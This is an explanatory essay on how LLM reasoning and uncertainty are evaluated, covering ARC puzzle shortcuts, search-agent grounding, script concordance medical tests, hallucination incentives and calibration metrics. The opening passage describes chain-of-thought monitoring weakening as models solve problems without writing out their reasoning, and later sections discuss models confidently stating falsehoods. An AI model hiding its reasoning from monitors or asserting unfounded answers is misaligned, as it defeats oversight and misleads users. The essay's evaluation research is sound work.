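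Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warn that this method misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as developers change how they build models. Some evidence suggests that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can solve a puzzle without writing out its reasoning may leave out steps it used, or write steps that played no part in the solution.

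A search agent, an LLM that looks things up before it answers, leaves a firmer record. Its queries and the pages they returned are events that took place, not the model's account of them. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, built a benchmark, SeekBench, that scores this record in three ways:

- **Grounding** is the share of reasoning steps whose factual content the retrieved evidence supports.
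- **Recovery** measures how soon an agent finds good evidence after a poor search.
- **Calibration** measures whether the agent answers when its evidence is clear and sufficient, and keeps searching when it is not.

Calibration here refers to whether an agent decides to answer, not how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. An agent that answers from poor evidence is overconfident in this sense, even if its answer is right.

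Experts labelled more than 1,800 steps in 190 records and agreed closely with each other (kappa above 0.8). LLM judges made it possible to score 28,493 records, though they agreed with the experts somewhat less well (0.69 to 0.75). Agents trained by trial and error to search were good at gathering evidence but weaker at reasoning from it, a difference that was not visible in their accuracy.

The recovery score measures outcome as well as process, because an agent also counts as having recovered if its final answer is correct. A lucky guess can therefore raise the score. A step can also match the evidence without depending on it, because the model might have known the fact already. To check whether the model relied on the retrieved page, a tester would have to change the page and see whether the answer changed too.

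### Changing the puzzle

In another ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a row of colours, coded as numbers, and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude gave the correct output, but its rule was to list the numbers that appear least often and return the second smallest (or the only one, if there is just one). For a row such as 2, 4, 7, both rules give 4. If the tester rearranges the row to 7, 2, 4, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 4. A tester can therefore rule out one of the two rules with a single new input, without relying on the model's description of its method.

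Testing a system on more inputs does not expose a shortcut if the shortcut gives the right answer on all of them. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box (the smallest rectangle that contains it). That rule would have worked on every test grid the designers had made for the puzzle. A tester has to suspect a shortcut before designing an input that exposes it, and the rules a system states can help with that, even if they are unreliable as evidence.

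In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used programs to generate 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. The two percentages would be about the same if a model either grasped a rule fully or missed it altogether, so the models must have got some grids right and others wrong on many puzzles. They may have had a rule that only partly worked, or had the right rule and made mistakes applying it. To tell which, one would have to check whether the wrong grids all fit some other rule.

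Changing the inputs can also make a puzzle harder for reasons unrelated to the rule. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten colour numbers with symbols such as "?" and "&" and gave GPT-5.2 the standard ARC puzzles. Its accuracy over two runs fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. They suspect that the model had adapted too closely to the usual numbers and may have been using numerical shortcuts. But rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read. A cleaner test would keep the digits and change which colour each one stands for, because this would disrupt rules like Gemini's but leave the format familiar.

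Millière and Rathkopf describe a similar dispute over letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which the models did badly without running code. If so, the lower scores may reflect poor counting rather than poor reasoning by analogy.

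### Looking inside the model

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, produced similar activity even when their rules differed considerably. Puzzles about the same concept, such as "inside and outside", grouped together much less clearly. The models might still represent containment in a less prominent part of this activity. The grouping by operation also does not show that the models use information about the operation to produce their answers.

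Millière and Rathkopf warn more generally that researchers can sometimes read a feature from a network's activity even though it contributes little to what the network does. To show that the feature matters, researchers have to alter it and see whether the output changes as predicted, as in the Othello experiment. For Gemini's puzzle, that would mean finding the activity that represents the sizes of the shapes, altering it, and seeing whether Gemini removed different shapes.

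A system may also have more than one procedure for the same task. Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the kind that makes 9 + 5 equal 2 on a clock. The network developed a general method while it still had memorised answers, and those answers interfered with its results on new sums until later training removed them. In such a case, neither "it memorised" nor "it understands addition" adequately describes the network.

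These methods work best on small networks. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a better tool for reading the concepts that a larger model represents partway through its computation. In preliminary tests, it identified intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. Researchers still cannot explain such models completely. Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team, which long aimed to understand networks fully, now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team. For now, a tester who wants to know which of two rules a leading model follows will usually learn more from a well-chosen new puzzle than from these methods.

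### Can an unintended rule show understanding?

One could object that grading rules as "intended" or "unintended" penalises models for not thinking like people. If a general method of addition counts as real competence however strange it is, a general method for grid puzzles should too. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to start from human abilities, because those are the ones we know. But they use human abilities to guide what to look for, without requiring other minds to match them.

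The objection has some merit for particular grades. In a puzzle about containment, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. The graders considered this an unintended substitute for the idea of being inside or outside a shape. But checking whether an area reaches the edge is a good way to tell whether it is outside, and a programmer might well use it. Gemini's rule fails to generalize because it works cell by cell. If the outside area contained a solid magenta square three cells wide, the rule would erase the square's rim and leave its centre. Anyone can check this failure without asking how people think.

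Most of the other evidence suggests that the unintended rules were also less general. When o3 used them, it produced the wrong grid almost half the time. Its grids nearly always matched its stated rules, so the errors usually came from the rules. The puzzles on which o3 used these rules may have been harder, but a rule that fits the demonstrations and fails on the next grid is inadequate even if the puzzle is hard.

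If an unusual rule kept working on every new grid, including those designed to break it, there would be no good reason to call it a shortcut. Beger and colleagues would still have a reason to want models to use human concepts, because people need to follow a model's explanations to work with it. They also accept that methods unlike ours can be an advantage in science, for instance in finding patterns in protein sequences.

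## Clinical judgment scored against a panel of doctors

Medical decisions often have no agreed answer, unlike ConceptARC puzzles, which each have one correct output grid. Two good doctors can read the same test result and disagree about how much it matters. Exams with a single right option tend to leave such cases out, so medical educators developed the script concordance test to cover them. It compares an examinee's judgments with those of a panel of doctors and gives partial credit for a judgment that only some panelists share.

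*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes a script as an organised body of knowledge about an illness, which a doctor recalls on meeting a patient and uses to weigh each new fact. Nobody can observe a script directly, so a script concordance test checks whether the examinee weighs new facts as experienced doctors do.

Each question presents a case and a hypothesis, adds one piece of information, and asks how the hypothesis changes. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, give the example of a 63-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department with weakness on her left side. The examinee is thinking of a stroke and then learns that she uses a vaginal oestrogen cream every day. The possible ratings are:

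- **−2:** the hypothesis is now "ruled out or almost ruled out"
- **−1:** it has become less probable
- **0:** its probability has not changed
- **+1:** it has become more probable
- **+2:** it is now "certain or almost certain"

Oestrogen pills can raise the risk of stroke, but little of the cream reaches the blood, so an experienced doctor might well answer 0.

Fournier and colleagues treat a 0 as a definite judgment that the information has no bearing on the hypothesis, not as "I don't know", and they note that novices find this hard to say. Examinees therefore have no way to abstain, and they don't report how sure they are of their ratings. The test examines how someone interprets uncertain evidence, which is only one part of epistemic competence.

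### Turning disagreement into a score

The panel answers the same questions as the examinees, and its answers become the key:

credit = panellists who chose that rating / panellists who chose the most common rating

Suppose 15 panellists split nine, four and two:

| Rating | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.44 |

The final score is the average credit multiplied by 100, so a score of 64 doesn't mean that 64% of the answers were correct. Even for doctors, 100 is not a realistic standard. On this question the panellists would average 0.75, or 0.70 if we leave each panellist's own vote out of the key, as a fair comparison with a model requires.

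Some benchmark makers estimate the highest achievable score when experts disagree. Epoch AI describes a benchmark outside medicine that scores a model by how closely its ratings of arguments correlate with experts' average ratings. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and the benchmark's makers used their disagreements to estimate that the highest achievable correlation is about 0.85.

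### How LLMs scored

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues turned the script concordance test into a benchmark for LLMs. Their February 2025 preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten datasets that cover several countries and specialties. Nine of the datasets had never been released, so the tested models had probably not trained on them. The team compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists).

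The preprint covers four models, and the journal version, published in NEJM AI later that year, covers ten. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the journal version's results. The table combines results from both versions, using the journal's figure where both give one.

| Model | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8 | Journal |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 (63.6 in the preprint) | Journal |
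| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8 | Preprint |
| o1-preview | 58.2 (58.5 in the preprint) | Journal |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5 | Journal |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4 | Preprint |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1 | Journal |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. The preprint also stresses that the models did much worse than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams. That is weaker evidence than the comparison with doctors who answered the same questions, because doctors don't come close to 100 on this kind of test either. On the three exams that Lubarsky and colleagues analysed, residents averaged between 68 and 71.

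McCoy's team also found that the models were "disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts" in their ratings and often treated a new fact as relevant when it should have changed nothing. ICT&Health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* (2025) reports that models had particular trouble with irrelevant facts. Experienced doctors quickly ignored them, while the models gave reasons for treating them as relevant.

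According to PcMED Project, models trained to reason at length overused strong answers the most, which suggests that this training makes models less flexible in uncertain cases. But o3 also had that training and scored highest, so the training cannot always lower scores. The models also differ in many other ways, and a cleaner comparison would use the same model with and without the training.

A model that answers +2 where most of the panel answered +1 has understood which way the evidence points but exaggerated its strength, which is a different fault from reacting to an irrelevant fact. On the exams that Lubarsky and colleagues studied, −2 and +2 together made up only 18 to 32% of panellists' answers, so a model that habitually chooses extremes will lose points even if its medical knowledge is sound. To see how much of the gap comes from this habit, a tester could merge −2 with −1 and +2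 with +1, then rescore both doctors and models on the three remaining ratings. If the gap closed, the models had mainly misjudged strength; otherwise, they had often got the direction wrong or reacted to facts that did not matter.

All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and results for newer ones are harder to interpret. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on a collection of medical benchmarks that includes the script concordance questions. It ranks models by win rate, which is how often a model outscores the others, averaged over the benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the automatically scored benchmarks, with a win rate of 0.66. Win rates compare models with one another across many tasks, so they don't show whether any model now judges new information as well as an attending physician.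 The script concordance questions have also been public since 2025, so newer models are more likely to have seen them in training.

### What an examinee can earn by answering 0

Lubarsky and colleagues asked how well someone could score without considering the cases. They took three published exams, each with a panel of at least 15 doctors, and calculated the score for answering 0 to every question. They also simulated random guessing.

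| Exam | All 0 | Random guessing | Students | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 52.2 | 35.8 | 51.6 | 71.2 |
| Neurology | 53.2 | 35.9 | 63.6 | 70.3 |
| General surgery | 51.7 | 42.6 | none took it | 68.1 |

On the radiation oncology exam, answering 0 to every question would have scored slightly higher than the average student. The panel's most common answer was 0 on only about a quarter of the questions, but 0 is in the middle of the scale, so a few panellists chose it on many of the others, where it earned partial credit. Lineberry and colleagues had already shown that this strategy could beat most examinees, but on an exam with a panel of only eight. On the other two exams in the table, the strategy would have scored well below average.

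Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real examinees were doing this. As a precaution, they recommend limiting the number of questions to which the panel's most common answer is 0. When they cut these from 22 to 6 on the radiation oncology exam, the score for answering 0 throughout fell to two standard deviations below the average, a common threshold for failing. The exam still ranked examinees almost as consistently as before. But the cut also removes questions that test whether examinees can recognise an irrelevant fact, and Lubarsky and colleagues acknowledge that testing this is one of the exam's distinctive strengths.

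Those questions seem to have troubled LLMs most, so the remedy is poorly suited to testing them. It is also less necessary, because a tester can easily see from a model's answers whether it keeps choosing 0. A better precaution is to publish the score for answering 0 every time beside the models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1, which is about what constant zeros earned on these three exams. The LLM benchmark uses different questions, so this proves nothing about Gemini, but anyone with the benchmark's answer key could calculate its all-0 score.

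### What the panel's disagreement represents

Educators usually attribute a panel's disagreement to the nature of medicine. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* gives two sources of uncertainty, missing information and a lack of evidence-based recommendations. *Learning-by-Concordance Approach in Health Professions Education*, a review, adds that a clinical problem may have several valid solutions. If panels disagree for these reasons, it makes sense to credit more than one answer. But the formula scores an answer by how many panelists chose it, so +1 and +2 in the example above would earn 1 and 0.44 even if they were equally reasonable.

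Doctors might also disagree because some are better at the task. Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, scored the same answers from 935 French students against three panels of 20 doctors. The students' median score was 69.1 with a panel of residents, 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with more experienced ones. Peyrony and colleagues call these differences small, and they may be small for ranking a large class. Individual students' scores changed more when the more experienced physicians replaced residents on the panel, typically ranging from a fall of 11.5 points to a rise of 4.1.

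An LLM is a single examinee, so a new panel could also move its score by several points, and o3 and GPT-4o are only 3.9 points apart. A new panel might shift both scores in the same direction and leave their order unchanged, but it could easily affect whether a model appears to match the residents.

The problem is worse with small panels. Fournier and colleagues recommend 15 members for important exams and warn that panels of fewer than ten are less reliable. *ER-Reason* (2025), an emergency medicine benchmark for LLMs, uses only three physicians for its questions of this kind because the work takes a lot of specialists' time. Under the usual formula, if three panellists each gave a different rating, all three ratings would earn full credit.

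Test makers also decide how much disagreement to keep. Fournier and colleagues regard moderate disagreement as useful, because questions that draw somewhat varied answers from the panel are better at separating novices from experienced doctors, but they regard large disagreement as noise. Peyrony's team also removed questions on which the experts differed too much. This is sensible for ranking students, but the remaining questions don't show how often doctors disagree in practice, and a test of judgment under uncertainty may be missing the most uncertain cases.

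A panel can also agree and be wrong. Doctors generally blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. A panel from 1975 might have rated bacteria as irrelevant to an ulcer, and anyone who disagreed would have lost marks. Adding more doctors from the same period would have made the answer key look more reliable without correcting the error.

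These explanations make different predictions, so researchers could partly separate them. They could ask the same doctors the same question a few weeks later to find out how much of the spread comes from inconsistency. They could also let the doctors explain their ratings to one another. If the disagreement disappeared because one doctor knew something the others didn't, it had come from a difference in knowledge. If it remained, real uncertainty would be more likely. Neither method would detect an error that all the doctors shared.

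Even when the majority is right, a different answer isn't necessarily bad. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* compared 160 chatbot answers with the majority view of experts, who agreed with each other only moderately. The researchers judged that 19 of the 68 answers that differed from the majority view raised no safety concern.

### Do LLMs disagree as doctors do?

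One way to check whether a model recognises that a question divides doctors is to ask it several times and see whether its answers vary, since a single answer cannot show this. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* did this with 180 questions from a pathology Delphi study, a structured survey used to seek consensus among experts. The researchers gave each of three older models five prompts per question. They counted a group as agreeing if the middle half of its ratings spanned no more than one point.

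The 24 human experts agreed on 78.3% of the questions. Each model's answers agreed with one another more often than that, even at the highest temperature tested (a higher temperature makes a model's word choices more random). The last column covers the 39 questions on which the experts disagreed.

| Respondents | Agreement on all 180 questions | Agreement on the 39 disputed questions |
|---|---|---|
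| Human experts | 78.3% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, highest temperature | 83.9% | 33 |
| GPT-4, highest temperature | 93.3% | 37 |
| Llama 3, highest temperature | 90.0% | 36 |

The models' answers were thus nearly always consistent on the questions that divided the experts. Using repeated answers from one of these models in place of a panel would have missed most of the experts' disagreement. However, asking one model five times is more like asking one doctor five times than asking five doctors, so we should not expect the variety of a panel. Five answers also give only a rough measure of spread. It would be fairer to ask the model to predict how 15 doctors would divide over the five ratings, and compare that with an actual panel's ratings.

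The script concordance test does not reward a model for being able to predict how the panellists disagree. In the example with the nine, four and two panellists, a model that always answered +1 would earn 1, even if it could not predict any disagreement, while a model that varied its answers in those proportions would average 0.75. To reward the ability to predict disagreement, a test would have to score the model's estimate of the whole distribution of answers.

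### Answers that Bayes' rule can check

For some questions, an examiner can calculate the correct answer instead of polling doctors. This requires a likelihood ratio, which compares how common a finding is in people with and without the disease:

likelihood ratio = P(finding | disease) / P(finding | no disease)

Bayes' rule then gives the new odds of disease:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

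Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a blood clot in the lung. The odds are 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. An imaginary test is positive in 90% of patients with a clot and in 30% of those without one, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives new odds of 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or 43%.

| New information | Likelihood ratio | New probability | Rating |
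|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 0.90 / 0.30 = 3 | 43% | +1 |
| Negative test | 0.10 / 0.70 = 0.14 | 3% | −2, if 3% counts as "almost ruled out" |
| A detail equally common with and without a clot | 1 | 20% | 0 |

If the 15 panellists had been rating the positive test, their key would give an examinee 0.44 for answering +2, "certain or almost certain", as four of them did, although the patient still probably has no clot. It would give 0.22 for answering 0, although the probability of a clot has more than doubled. A key based on Bayes' rule would give no credit for either answer.

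The calculation also shows that the scale is confusing. Its end points describe how probable the hypothesis is after the new information, while the points between them describe how the probability has changed. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 is strong evidence, but it raises a disease's probability from 2% to only 17%. An examinee who takes +2 to mean "strong evidence" will still choose it. If the LLM benchmark words its scale this way, some of the models' extreme ratings may come from this reading rather than from overconfidence. Asking for a probability would avoid the problem.

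A calculated key could also show whether the models or the doctors update more accurately. The psychologist Ward Edwards described a classic experiment in 1968. One bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, eight red and four blue. The probability that it is the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically say between 70 and 80%. If doctors on a panel are similarly cautious, a model that updates correctly will look too extreme beside them. But doctors may not respond to medical evidence as people do to poker chips, and the models may be overconfident, so agreement with a panel can't show which of them is more accurate.

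Bayes' rule cannot fully replace the panel. Many findings have likelihood ratios that researchers have never measured, and a ratio from one hospital may not hold in another with different patients. Two findings may also overlap, so a doctor who multiplies their ratios counts the same evidence twice. Many script concordance questions concern treatment, where the answer depends on both the probabilities and how much a patient minds each risk.

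Even when the likelihood ratio for a finding is known, including it in the question reduces the task to arithmetic. An examiner who wants to test clinical judgment can put the ratio in the answer key but leave it out of the question, so that the model must know roughly how informative the finding is. Other tests, such as *BayesBench* (2026), evaluate how LLMs' beliefs change as evidence accumulates over a conversation.

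Under a third kind of answer key, a model gets credit for recognising that it cannot yet decide. This matters in practice because models also struggle to list possible diagnoses for full cases when information is lacking, as Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports. In 27 of the 135 trials in the benchmark from *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the case is deliberately equivocal or lacks the information needed for a diagnosis, and the model should say that it needs to know more.

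In a pilot, GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, gave the correct diagnosis in 93.5% of the other 108 trials, with an average confidence of 78.4%. It was therefore underconfident, whereas the models on the script concordance test rated new information too strongly. These results do not conflict, because the two tests used different models and different kinds of questions, but they show that "LLMs are overconfident" is too simple a conclusion.

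GPT-4.1 nano judged correctly whether it needed more information in 83.7% of the trials. If the answer key marked only the 27 deliberately undecidable cases as needing more information, a model that always judged that it had enough would have been right 80% of the time.

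## Factual questions: when guessing scores better than admitting ignorance

Most tests of factual knowledge give one point for a right answer and none for any other response, so "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. This rule helps explain why LLMs still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods as fact, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A revised version appeared in Nature in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

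Their main example uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives results for two of the company's models. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

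### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering scores better on average whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still earns 0:

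average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). If we call that threshold t and solve for L, we get the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above a chosen level of confidence:

L = t / (1 − t)

For example, an examiner who wants answers only when the model is more than 75% sure should deduct 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points for each error. The next table shows SimpleQA scores under several penalties, in points per 100 questions.

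| Confidence threshold | Penalty for an error | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 50% | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 75% | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 90% | 9 | −212 | −651 |

The models' ranking reverses at a penalty of only about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 4%. At a penalty of 1, both models score lower than a program that always says "I don't know". When gpt-5-thinking-mini chose to answer, it was right only 46% of the time.

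These scores are somewhat unfair, because nobody had told the models that they would lose points for errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore recommend "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is large, as students do in exams.

Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA with and without a stated scoring rule. Without one, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. They then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, and o4-mini's stayed about the same, at 20.2%. The original accuracy scores had therefore ranked the two models wrongly even on how many questions they could answer correctly when told to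 guess.

The instruction made GPT-5-mini answer questions it had skipped or would have skipped, amounting to about 62% of the whole test, but this raised its accuracy by only about 6 percentage points. If its other results stayed the same, it got roughly one in eleven of these extra answers right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. It had mostly abstained on the questions it was likely to get wrong.

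### Why models produce false answers at all

Models hallucinate before anyone tests them, so scoring can't be the original cause. In ordinary text, "her birthday is" usually comes before a date, so a model that has learned to imitate such text will tend to supply one. If it has never come across the person's birthday, it can do no better than spread its probability over 365 dates. Each of those probabilities may be reasonable, but whichever date the model picks is almost certain to be wrong.

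Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning a language model into a classifier. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and its test is an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. They prove that, roughly,

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification

A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must state many false ones. For arbitrary facts like these, a rough minimum error rate can be estimated from how often each fact occurs in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data occur exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, since every capital occurs many times. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

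The proofs assume training data without errors, so cleaning up the data would not solve the problem. But they cover only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Later training can teach a model to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage developers from teaching this. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its grading instructions could still lead graders to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

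To show the effect, they tested a simple precaution on four leading models of the time. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The share of wrong answers in this table is each model's accuracy minus its score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
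|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the check improves every model's score. When the researchers stated the penalty in the question, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but still too rarely. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points.

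This shows that accuracy scores can make a useful precaution look harmful, but we don't know how much of today's hallucination is due to them, because nobody has compared similar models developed under different scoring rules. Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, even though most leaderboards ranked models by accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. The right threshold varies too, since a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift.

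### Penalised scores in late 2026

The best-known test that penalises errors is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Each wrong answer therefore carries a penalty of 1, and guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those where it abstained or answered partially.

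At launch in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% of all questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%.

Scores are much higher now. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. The new version has 3,000 questions and leaves out many that had become too easy, so the improvement since 2025 is larger than the rise in scores. Memorising published questions is unlikely to explain the improvement, because 86 models scored almost the same on public and private questions.

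Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right (about 12 out of 21). With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than the 0 it would get by abstaining on every question. However, the model might abstain more if it knew about the penalty.

A model that knows more is not always more likely to hold back when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). The two differences cancelled out, so both models scored about 43.

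A low hallucination rate can also be misleading, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes third with 8%. OpenAI makes the related point that a small model with no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with a little Māori has the harder task of estimating whether it can answer correctly.

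Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now includes abstention in a headline score, the Intelligence Index, much as Kalai and colleagues recommended. The index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. But with this combination, a model's index can fall when it replaces abstentions with correct answers. Suppose that, on 1% of all questions, Fable 5.2 gave a correct answer where it now abstains. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, and its index would fall very slightly. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones avoids this problem.

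### How calibration error can mislead

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, requires models to state how confident they are in each answer. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the exam, *Humanity's Last Exam*, ranks models by accuracy and also reports their calibration error.

To calculate the error, a program usually sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence. For each group, it subtracts the share of right answers from the average confidence and squares the difference. It then averages the squares, giving larger groups more weight, and takes the square root. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 20% right. The gaps are 30 and 40 percentage points, so

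calibration error = √(0.5 × 0.30² + 0.5 × 0.40²) ≈ 0.35

or 35 points. When the exam came out, the models it tested had an accuracy below 10% and an error above 80 points. The three most accurate models on the current leaderboard do much better, as the next table shows. Its last column gives the approximate error that each would have if it claimed to be 100% sure of every answer.

| Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% sure |
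|---|---|---|
| 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

Much of the apparent progress in calibration could come from higher accuracy alone. A model that always claims to be certain has a calibration error of over 90 points if it gets less than 10% right, but 45 points if it gets 55% right, even if it is no better at telling which of its answers are correct. The most accurate model's error is only a little lower than if it always claimed certainty, and the third most accurate model's is hardly lower at all. The second has nearly the same accuracy as the third but a far smaller error, so even leading models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. The leaderboard probably omits some of the strongest systems, since Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 59.1% for Fable 5.1 on the exam.

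The exam's questions may exaggerate models' overconfidence, because a question qualified only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. Errors in the answer key, discussed in the section on science, can also make a confident correct answer look overconfident.

A low calibration error is not enough either. A model that gives every answer the same uninformative confidence, like model A in the first section, can have an error of zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always states 0% confidence also has an error of zero if it hallucinates every time, and the largest possible error if it is always right.

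A tester therefore also needs to know whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Constant confidence gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The Brier score rewards both calibration and separation.

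### Do models have any signal of their own uncertainty?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues claim that when an LLM writes "I'm not sure", the words don't reflect any internal signal of confidence. The SimpleQA experiments give some reason to doubt this. GPT-5-mini mostly abstained where it would have been wrong, and when the four larger models withheld answers that disagreed, between two thirds and four fifths of those answers were wrong. But this evidence is behavioural, and a model might abstain because a question looks obscure, without any information about whether it could answer correctly.

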